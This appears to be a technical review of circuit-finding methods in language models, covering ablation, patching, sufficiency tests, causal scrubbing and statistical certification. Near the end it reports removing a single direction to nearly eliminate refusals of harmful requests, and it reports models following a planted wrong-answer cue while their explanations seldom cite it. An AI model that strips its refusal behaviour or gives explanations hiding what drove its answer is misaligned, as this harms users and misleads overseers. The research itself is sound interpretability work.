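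Optimal ablation needs balanced prompts. If the right answer were "Mary" nine times in ten, a constant that favoured "Mary" would increase the loss only slightly, even if the head normally contributed a lot. The method also requires training the constant, usually by gradient descent starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains it to minimise the ordinary prediction loss on the task, not the distance from the model's normal output. Two studies that both report optimal ablation may therefore have used different constants.

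Mean ablation depends on which prompts go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because averaging over the task's own prompts would have preserved whatever they all share, including the fact that one name occurs twice, which the circuit relies on. They averaged separately within each sentence template to keep the grammar at each position the same. They had tried zero ablation and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant.

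### Damage to machinery that many tasks share

A realistic replacement value does not prevent another false positive. Removing a component that every task needs will also ruin the task under study, and Li and Subramani's experiments, where ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own, suggest that this is common. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other tasks:

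net = min(1, necessity for this task) − average over other tasks of max(0, necessity for that task).

A circuit with a necessity of 0.9 for its own task and an average of 0.3 for the others has a net score of 0.6. The limits in the formula prevent a circuit from gaining credit for excessive damage, or for improving one control task while harming another.

The correction can change a verdict. One of the methods they tested was EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between two activations. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, it matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top-ranked heads recurred from task to task. A low net score does not show that the model can do without those heads. It counts against the claim that they belong to a mechanism for this behaviour in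 particular, and it depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. (Specificity controls, which vary the intervention and keep the task, address a different worry.)

### Why single removals miss some causes

Necessity tests can also make the opposite error and miss a real cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this problem to the theory of causation behind the tests. In the philosopher David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined, and the OR-network is one.

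Two components can also hide each other's effects without being exact copies, if a later component levels off at high inputs. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the input of a logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). With both active, the output is 0.9997. Removing either one lowers it to 0.982, a change an experimenter would probably ignore, but removing both lowers it to 0.5.

Mueller argues that such cases are rare in everyday life but very common in neural networks, where many neurons in a layer act at once and researchers can often delete a large share of a model's weights with little loss. He concludes that ablation methods probably miss more components than researchers assume, and that nobody knows how many or what kind. He shows that ablation does miss components, but the evidence from deleted weights is indirect, since deleting unused weights would give the same result as deleting redundant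 ones.

A related case is preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have hit it if Suzy had missed. In a network, a primary component may keep a backup inactive. Mueller considers preemption easier to deal with than overdetermination, because an experimenter can remove the components already found and look for new ones that begin to affect the behaviour. With overdetermination, there may be no first component to find.

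Testing every combination is impossible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and testing all of these would still miss a group of eleven interchangeable heads. Mueller recommends greedy searches over sets, more varied prompts, and tests that switch a component on when it is normally inactive as well as off when it is active. Switching a component on can reveal its effect even when another component could produce the same result, just as throwing either of two rocks can break a bottle when neither was going to be thrown.

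He raises a second difficulty, about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can shape an intermediate step that the behaviour needs, and removing the component may still leave the output unchanged.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The name movers and their eight backups are the best-known example of preemption in a language model. Wang and colleagues included the backups in the circuit even though they are normally dormant, and proposed a criterion, completeness, designed to detect when a circuit leaves such components out. For every subset K of the circuit's components, they ask whether

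score of the circuit without K ≈ score of the whole model without K.

Suppose a proposed circuit lacks the backups, and K is the set of name movers. Without K, the circuit has nothing left to copy the name, so its score falls sharply, but the whole model without K still scores about 3.38. This mismatch shows that the circuit is missing something. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them or search for ones that produce a large mismatch. The published circuit did much better than a simpler one, but it failed the hardest of these tests.

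Later work found that backup copying explains only part of the recovery. GPT-2 small also has two negative heads, which lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured each later head's contribution before and after ablating the three name movers, and attributed 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads. These heads suppress a name that earlier layers already favour, so ablating the name movers leaves them less to suppress. They contribute to the recovery by opposing the right name less, not by holding a spare copy of it. The logit difference can therefore stay intact while support for the right name and opposition to it both fall.

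Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, went beyond this task by ablating individual heads on ordinary training text. They found self-repair across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two contributing mechanisms. The last normalisation step rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Small groups of neurons also normally erase part of a signal, and they erase less of it when the signal is weaker. An ablation score for one head therefore includes the response of the rest of the network.

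### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of gate through which components combine. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its inputs are. In an OR gate, it is active if at least one input is. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share. The two directions of activation patching, noising and denoising, detect these gates differently. Noising copies altered activations into a normal run, and denoising copies normal activations into an altered run.

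| Gate with two inputs | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one to an altered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect lost | Effect lost | Nothing returns |
| OR | No change | Effect lost | Effect returns |
| ADDER | Part lost | Effect lost | Part returns |

Noising one connection at a time therefore detects AND gates and misses OR gates, while denoising does the reverse. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Methods that remove connections in sequence, or train gates on them together, can recover part of an OR gate, because one input becomes important once the other is removed. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that estimate each effect from a gradient recover none of it.

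The gates also explain why a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without being necessary for it. The smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour contains both inputs to every AND gate but only one input to every OR gate, since either is enough. The smallest set of components whose removal destroys the behaviour contains both inputs to every OR gate but only one input to every AND gate. A method that rewards small, sufficient circuits will therefore discard the other OR inputs, which can sustain the behaviour after the circuit is removed.

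Chen and colleagues propose running both procedures and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The comparison works only if the two searches are equally strict, because a weak ADDER connection that one search misses will look like part of another gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined different functions that the task required. The scheme fits preemption less well because none of the gates includes negation, which is needed to describe a primary component that switches off its backup.

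### Searching for components that matter together

Gong's conditional co-ablation looks for backups by removing a known primary set first. It ranks each remaining component by

growth = loss from removing it after the primary set is gone − loss from removing it from the intact model.

In the OR-network, setting B to 0 doesn't change the output while A works, but changes it on half the runs once A is fixed at 0. Removing an irrelevant component has no effect in either case, so the comparison distinguishes a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. On the task with Mary and John, the method recovered the known backup heads, and Gong also applied it to eight other models from six architecture families. But it requires a primary set to start from, which an experimenter may not have if several equal causes mask one another's effects.

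Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid this requirement by scoring sets of attention heads. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each head an adjustable weight. At each step it samples several sets, favouring heads with high weights, and patches each set with activations from a matched prompt. It then adjusts the weights towards the sets whose patching reduces the model's performance most. The sets start large, so that one set can include both a component and its backup, and shrink during training.

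The method can also hold some downstream components at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. In GPT-2 small, this reverses the ranking of the name movers and their backups, as measured by the loss in logit difference.

| Heads patched | Others free to respond | With pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups appear about five times as important as the name movers they back up, but with pinning the name movers appear almost twice as important as the backups.

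The comparison covered five tasks and three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Necessity was averaged over circuits of up to about 25 heads, with more weight on small circuits. JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one setting per model and 0.67 with settings tuned to each task. EAP-IG scored 0.51, but exact patching of one head at a time scored 0.64. The practical gain from considering sets of heads therefore looks small on these tasks, although training on large sets first gave better results than training on single heads throughout. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97.

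Pinning lowered the average scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, even though it gives the more intuitive ranking of the name movers. One likely reason is that the necessity score lets the other heads respond, so a circuit scores well only if it includes the backups. Pinning identifies the components that the model relies on in normal operation. In a redundant network, these differ from the full set that one must remove to stop the behaviour, which is the set that the necessity score favours.

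### Why patching and ablation disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that redundancy can make patching and ablation disagree even if nothing in the network repairs itself. In the simplest version of the model, components add their contributions to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let c be one component's contribution on the current prompt and c′ its contribution on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Then

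patching changes the score by c′ − c,

ablation changes the score by −c.

The effect of patching a component does not limit the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. Suppose three components each contribute −0.5 to the score on the current prompt and 1 on the other prompt, and a constant adds 0.5. The score on the current prompt is −1, and the answer is correct when the score is negative. Patching one component with its value from the other prompt raises the score to 0.5, which flips the answer. Setting one component to zero raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays correct. Setting all three to zero raises it to 0.5, which flips the answer. An experimenter would therefore think each component decisive after only patching, but dispensable after only ablating them one at a time.

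The disagreement between ablation and patching must come from the replacement value. Khemais presents it as a contrast between changing activations and changing weights, because the study's ablations delete directions from weight matrices. But Khemais also proves that, for a single component, deleting a direction from the weights gives the same results throughout the network as deleting it from the activation. Ablation removes support for the right answer, while patching from an opposite prompt also adds support for the wrong one, as in the last row of the earlier table of replacements. Necessity scores based on such patches can therefore overstate how much the model needs a component.

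The predicted pattern occurs in a trained network. Khemais trained small transformers to look up a value by its key, with a marker showing whether the prompt contained the key itself or a stand-in that the network had to translate first. In one network, patching the output of the first feed-forward block shifted the score by a median of 1.043 times the gap between the two formats and changed the answer in 85% of cases. After ablation at the same place, 57% of answers were still right. In nearly all the errors, the network had treated the stand-in as the key itself, so the ablation had damaged the translation but not the lookup.

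In another of these networks, removing more components did less harm on some prompts. Deleting one head made the network translate plain keys, which need no translation, and it gave the resulting wrong answer on 93% of those prompts. Also deleting the feed-forward block in the same layer restored accuracy on those prompts to 99.7%, but the network then failed to translate the stand-ins 97.7% of the time. On the plain-key prompts, the head alone would have a high necessity score, while the head and block together would have a score near zero.

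Under the simple theory, such a reversal can occur if the contributions that a deletion removes do not cancel out between the two formats. Khemais found that the contributions removed by the larger deletion did not cancel out. The theory assumes that deleting one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, which is generally false when a feed-forward block takes the output of a deleted head as input. Khemais derives a correction for this case. In an initial 14 ablations, the size of the measured interaction seemed to cleanly separate the cases that the simple theory predicted well from those it did not. When Khemais extended the test to 39 ablations, nine were exceptions. The theory still tended to predict less well when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

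### Removing twenty connections

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, combined a removal test with several comparisons. A model should favour nouns for people after "The bridge was inspected by the" and nouns for things after "The bridge was flooded by the". The score was the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They kept only the sentence pairs that a model got right, a little under half of the total, so the results do not cover its failures.

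They ranked each model's connections with EAP-IG and removed the top 20 by patching in activations from the other sentence of the pair. For comparison, they removed other sets of 20 ranked between 21st and 200th, either consecutive in the ranking or chosen at random. The table gives the share of the gap between the two sentences' scores that remained after removal. For the comparison sets, it gives the result for the most damaging one.

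| Model | Top 20 removed | Worst set of neighbours | Worst of 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The necessity score is one minus the remaining share, so the top 20 connections score between 0.94 and 0.99. Random sets of the same size from the whole network did no comparable damage either. These comparisons make it very unlikely that just any 20 fairly important connections would have had the same effect.

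Punzo and colleagues then looked for a backup circuit by deleting the top 20 and repeating the search on what was left. The best circuit they found recovered between 1.6% and 5.6% of the gap. After they deleted the whole discovered circuit, which has thousands of connections, the best one they found recovered less than 0.05%. They caution that this search could miss redundancy spread over many connections.

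The new search adds little to the removal test, though. If a backup had taken over, the score would have stayed high after the first removal, as it did when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. In Gemma, the share remaining after removal and the share recovered by the new search are both 0.056.

The role of the 20 connections is less certain. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first feed-forward block, which Punzo and colleagues think prepares information about the verb for later layers. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the verb, so patching that connection is close to changing the verb in the prompt. Any model that relies on the verb would then lose the behaviour, whatever mechanism it used afterwards. Removing only the later connections would better test whether the model needs a particular mechanism for animacy.

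## Testing whether the circuit is enough

A circuit can be necessary for a behaviour without being able to produce it. Removing either input to an AND gate stops the output, but neither input alone can switch the gate on. Researchers therefore also test sufficiency, which is how well a circuit produces the behaviour when the rest of the network does not contribute to it.

### Isolation and insertion

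In an isolation test, the experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt, lets the circuit compute as usual, and replaces the activations of everything outside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines sufficiency this way, with replacement values from a run on an altered prompt. An insertion test is denoising applied to the whole circuit: the experimenter copies its activations from a normal run into one that lacks the behaviour, such as a run on a prompt with the opposite answer. The same score serves for both:

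sufficiency = (score with the circuit − baseline score) / (intact score − baseline score).

In the isolation test, the baseline is the score when the experimenter replaces the circuit as well. In the insertion test, it is the score of the altered run before anything is copied in. A sufficiency of 0 means the circuit restores nothing, and 1 means it restores the intact score. *MIB* uses the isolation version and calls it faithfulness.

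What a score between 0 and 1 means depends on the baseline. Suppose the right name leads by 3 logits in the normal run and trails by 3 in the altered run, which serves as the baseline. A circuit that brings the two names level scores (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so a circuit favours the right name only if it scores above 0.5. If the baseline were 0 instead, a circuit that scored 0.5 would put the right name ahead by 1.5 logits.

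The two designs also differ in how much the circuit must compute by itself. In isolation, it has to carry out every step from the prompt to the answer. In insertion, its activations come from an intact run, where components outside the circuit helped to compute them. A name mover head could score well on insertion because earlier heads had already directed its attention to the right name. In isolation, it would fail unless the circuit included those earlier heads.

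### When the two designs disagree

In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) tried both designs on the same kind of decision. The model, Qwen3-14B, read hospital discharge summaries and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, and reasoned in text about which codes applied. It wrote each code, such as N18.9, one character at a time. The first letter indicates a broad clinical area. The score, or margin, was the model's log-odds for the letter it wrote against all other letters.

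For the insertion test, Saha Roy copied the outputs of selected heads into another patient's summary, at a point where the model had written a different letter. This context favoured a different letter by a median of 8.7 nats, or odds of about 6,000 to 1. For the isolation test, Saha Roy kept the outputs of the selected heads and replaced those of all the other heads at that position with their averages. The table gives results for the heads, out of 1,600, that mattered most on each summary.

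| Heads selected | Share of the original margin left in isolation | Sufficiency by insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About −0.6 | 0.45 |
| 40 | About −0.6 | 0.78 |
| 100 | About −0.6 | 0.89 |

In the isolation test, the model came to favour other letters no matter how many of these heads it kept. In the insertion test, these heads restored most of the original preference. A set of eight heads chosen for all summaries together restored even more (0.67), while random sets of up to 100 heads restored at most 0.09.

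Isolation is the right test of the claim that a circuit produces a behaviour by itself, and the selected heads fail it. Saha Roy concludes that isolation does not test sufficiency, because averaging out some 1,500 heads removes the base that the selected heads build on, but this goes too far. Insertion supports the narrower claim that the selected heads carry most of what distinguishes one decision from the other at that position. Their outputs already contain whatever the model worked out while reading and reasoning, so the high insertion score does not show how the model arrived at the letter. Isolation also used averages as replacement values, while insertion used activations from another summary, which may explain part of the disagreement between the tests.

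Insertion scores become unstable when the two runs barely differ, because their denominator approaches zero. Saha Roy left out cases with a difference below 1 nat. This removed 0.5% of the first-letter choices but 29% of the choices between two similar codes.

### A circuit of eighteen neurons and one head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured both the necessity and the sufficiency of a very small circuit. The model, Pythia-1b, should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". In the circuit, ten neurons at the subject process its grammatical number, one attention head carries the number to the last position, and eight neurons there promote or oppose the matching verb.

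The score was the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages lowered it to 0.76, so the necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 0.78. Copying in the circuit's activations from the sentence with the other subject took the score to −2.29. Changing the subject itself takes it to −3.48, so the sufficiency is

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83.

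For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on the same head and all the neurons in the relevant layers at the same two positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as the original 18. Necessity rose only to 0.83 and sufficiency to 0.88, so the 18 neurons account for nearly all of the effect that neurons have along this route.

They chose insertion because it is hard to define everything outside a circuit, especially when testing a single component. They also say that the circuit is not the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. The comparison set leaves out the first feed-forward block at the subject because ablating it damages the model in general. They suspect that this block constructs the number feature, so the circuit may transport number without computing it.

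Yao and colleagues picked some of the neurons by hand and do not guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or the best. The circuit generalised to 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 0.73 and a sufficiency of 0.82, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

### Causal scrubbing

These scores measure only how much of a behaviour a set of components can restore. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of what the components do. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small causal model, in which each component computes a stated variable. Two inputs count as equivalent for a component if its variable has the same value on both. The researcher then swaps each component's activations between equivalent inputs. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should persist.

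*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. Replacing its activation with one from a different even number should leave the output unchanged.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that the swaps affect every connection in the network. Connections outside the proposed circuit get activations from randomly chosen inputs, while those inside it get activations from random inputs that match the original on the relevant variable. In the task with Mary and John, suppose the hypothesis is that a head signals only whether the right name comes first or second. Scrubbing would replace the head's output with its output on a sentence about two other people, with the right name in the same place. If the head also passed on the name itself, and later heads used it, performance would fall.

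The test shows what information later layers use, which may be less than what a component carries. The component in the first example might carry the exact number, but swapping one even number for another would still have no effect if later layers responded only to whether the number was even.

An explanation can also pass the test because it contains too few claims. If no two inputs are equivalent for any component under the explanation, each activation can only be replaced with itself, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

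*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, calls causal scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated explanations. The number of paths through a branching network grows exponentially, and causal scrubbing must compute each path separately. ACDC keeps the computation manageable by testing only whether connections matter, not what information they carry.

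Few circuits are likely to pass the full test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with mostly zero weights to make them easier to understand, but even their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, one of the method's two conditions was already much harder to satisfy than a mean-ablation test.

### Components that are trivially sufficient

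The whole model is always sufficient because there is nothing outside it to replace. Its score is therefore the intact score, and the formula gives 1. In Saha Roy's experiment, inserting all 1,600 heads at once restored the original margin exactly.

A necessity test and a preference for small circuits do not exclude such cases. For example, the logits depend on the prompt only through the state of the residual stream at the last position, just before the model converts it to logits. Copying this state into another run reproduces the original logits exactly, so the state's sufficiency is 1.

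Replacing this state with a constant gives the same logits on every prompt. If those logits favour "Mary" by some amount, the right name leads by that amount when the answer is "Mary" and trails by the same amount when it is "John". If the prompts are balanced between the two names, the average lead is 0, the same as if the experimenter had replaced every component in the model, so the necessity is also 1. The state counts as small because it is a single vector, but the model has already worked out the answer by this point, so the perfect scores don't show how it did so.

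The residual streams at all positions after any one layer would also get both perfect scores, because all later computation depends on the prompt only through them.

In practice, researchers exclude these cases by deciding in advance what a circuit may contain. *MIB* builds circuits from attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them, so the residual stream itself is not a candidate. To avoid favouring one circuit size, it measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and estimates two areas:

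circuit performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

circuit–model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections. Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can push faithfulness above 1. This raises the performance ratio, but the distance treats a faithfulness of 1.3 as no better than 0.7, because both differ equally from the full model.

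### How the score depends on the ablation

Even for a fixed circuit, the score depends on what replaces the rest of the network. Suppose the proposed circuit for the OR-network consists of A alone and leaves out its copy, B.

| Value put in place of B | Accuracy with A kept | Accuracy with both replaced | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 75% | 50% | 0.5 |
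| Value from the opposite input | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

B has no influence on the output when it is zero, so setting B to zero makes A appear fully sufficient. If B is instead given its value from a random input, the output wrongly switches on in a quarter of runs.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that scores for circuits in transformers are also sensitive to the ablation method. The altered prompt matters too. *MIB* points out that if this prompt replaces one of the names with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than whether it can choose between Mary and John. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, activation patching made good scores much easier to reach than mean ablation did, but gave less complete circuits.

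Researchers also differ in which parts of the model they keep when they test a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two rules for testing a circuit made of connections. The strict rule keeps only the selected connections, while the loose rule keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. The loose rule raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points because it kept many connections that the search had rejected.

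### Several circuits for one behaviour

When the replacement value is zero, A alone is sufficient in the OR-network, and so is B alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of some larger toy models and found that several different circuits met the usual criteria.

A single sufficient circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits for addition, for entity binding, and for an equal mixture of the two tasks. In the entity-binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the contents of one box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

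| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture of tasks worked on both, although the circuit found on each task alone failed on the other task. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. Anyone who looked only at the mixture circuit's faithfulness could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

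A circuit that is enough for one variant of a task may not be enough for another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing features such as the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, then tested the circuit from each variant on others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant, but 0.27 when the prompt asked about the eighth.

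*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. The researchers gave five Pythia models the task of copying a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of token. But connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

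Redundancy is a plausible explanation, because a search needs to keep only one input to an OR gate, and tiny differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Their method detected this difference, so its negative result for token frequency is not simply due to a weak test. The method could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.01 to 0.03, or differences between token positions.

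The two studies varied different things, so their results are compatible. Both show that testing a circuit on other inputs is more informative than comparing lists of connections. But a circuit that works on two kinds of input may contain a separate mechanism for each, so transfer does not prove that the mechanism is shared. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore also swapped internal activations between common and rare tokens, and found the activations interchangeable.

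### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, study how many interventions are needed to establish a claim about a circuit. Their main test is a form of insertion. In the task with Mary and John, they run the model on one prompt and replace the outputs of a set of heads at only the last token with outputs from a prompt that has the opposite answer. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. They define circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set for which the intervention succeeds more often than a threshold rate, such as 90%.

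They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small. In each of the other five models it had two, and only one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient. The circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described is larger partly because it includes the heads that determine which name to copy. Of 30 small recurrent networks that were perfectly accurate on another task, ten had a circuit of two units, nineteen had a circuit of three and one had a circuit of four.

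These sizes depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some of the five models needed three heads. In one of them, the size rose from two heads to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. Yao and colleagues likewise found that different heads carried grammatical number early and late in Pythia-1b's training, although the model had learned agreement early on.

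### The cost of certifying a claim

He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule that asserts a claim with probability at most α if the claim is false. The cost of a certificate depends on how closely the real mechanism resembles one that would make the claim false. They express this as an information distance,

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w_a D(P_a ‖ P′_a),

where w_a is the share of trials spent on intervention a, θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, and D is the KL divergence, here in nats. P_a is the distribution of outcomes of intervention a under the real mechanism, and P′_a is the distribution under θ′. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible.

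If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. This is the situation of someone who watches the A-network and the B-network run normally and wants to know whether A affects the output. If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to be reached eventually needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is ln 20 / 0.01 = 3.00 / 0.01, or about 300 interventions. A set of heads that succeeds 94% of the time, tested against a threshold of 90%, has a D* of about 0.01. If it succeeded only 91% of the time, D* would fall to about 0.0006 and the minimum would rise to about 5,200 interventions. Near the threshold, the cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

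This is a lower limit. In tests on recurrent networks and GPT-2 models, the certificates took 3.5 to 19 times that many interventions, which would be roughly 1,000 to 6,000 in the first example.

The usual practice uses fewer resources but is riskier. A researcher estimates the success rate of each candidate set on a batch of prompts and accepts the claim if any estimate clears the threshold. This can lead to false claims being accepted because the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 trials. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) had already applied this kind of statistical guarantee to the score of a single given circuit.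 He and colleagues extend it to claims about whether any sufficient circuit of a certain size exists.

### What the audits certified

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each. Before the live tests, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads suffice", along with the candidate sets of heads and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted with 80% confidence.

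The researchers chose claims that a pilot study had already supported and ran only the tests they expected to have the resources for, so the high success rate does not mean that claims about circuits are usually true. The three claims that were not certified may still be true. The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so it allows some mistakes across this many claims, but every certified set also cleared its threshold on new prompts.

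Showing that no smaller set suffices takes many more interventions, because the experimenter must rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. He and colleagues certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which gave the exact size. The circuit for recalling capital cities had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

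The certificates cover the outputs of attention heads at the last token, on prompts like those tested. They do not show how earlier components computed the answer, whether the model would fail without these heads, or whether feed-forward blocks could also carry the answer.

For refusal, the researchers tested removal as well as insertion. In five models, they certified that there is a single direction whose removal from the residual stream prevents refusal for more than 90% of harmful requests. On a test set of 572 harmful requests, removing the certified direction cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. A response counted as a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens, so a model that declined in other words, or later in its response, would have counted as complying.

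## Ruling out effects that any intervention would produce

An intervention can change a model's output for reasons that have nothing to do with the variable under study. Deleting a direction for grammatical number, for example, might leave the activation in a state that later layers handle badly, or remove something that every sentence needs. A specificity control is a second intervention that matches the first as closely as possible but lacks the variable. The evidence for the claim is then the difference between the two effects:

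specificity = effect of the tested intervention − effect of the control.

If erasing the grammatical number direction lowers the model's score by 0.5 points and erasing a control direction lowers it by 0.4, only the 0.1-point difference needs to be explained by grammatical number.

### What the control should match

The control should act at the same layer as the intervention being tested, since heads and directions at some depths matter more than those at others. It should also make an edit of the same size. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can change the activation by very different amounts. If the activation is (6, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 6 and erasing (0, 1) removes 1.

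The control direction should also come from the same fitting procedure. A procedure that fits directions to real activations tends to find directions along which those activations vary, and a random direction may not be one of them. The researcher can instead scramble the labels, run the same procedure on the same activations, and intervene on the resulting direction. Hewitt and Liang applied a similar idea to probes, using random tags.

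Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that different kinds of evidence need different controls.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of an effect | These components matter for almost any text | Components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Activations copied from another run shift the output | Any foreign activation would shift it | Activations from a run in which the variable has a different value |
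| Editing a fitted direction shifts the output | Any direction fitted in this way would shift it | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

### A cue with a known effect

Eftekharizadeh used these controls in September 2026 to test whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on whatever caused the answer. The models read multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, after a cue that named a wrong option: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)."

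Without the cue, the models gave the answer it named on about 22% of the 2,116 questions. Adding the cue raised this rate by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B, so it caused many of the answers. Yet the models' explanations included it as a reason in only 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases, respectively.

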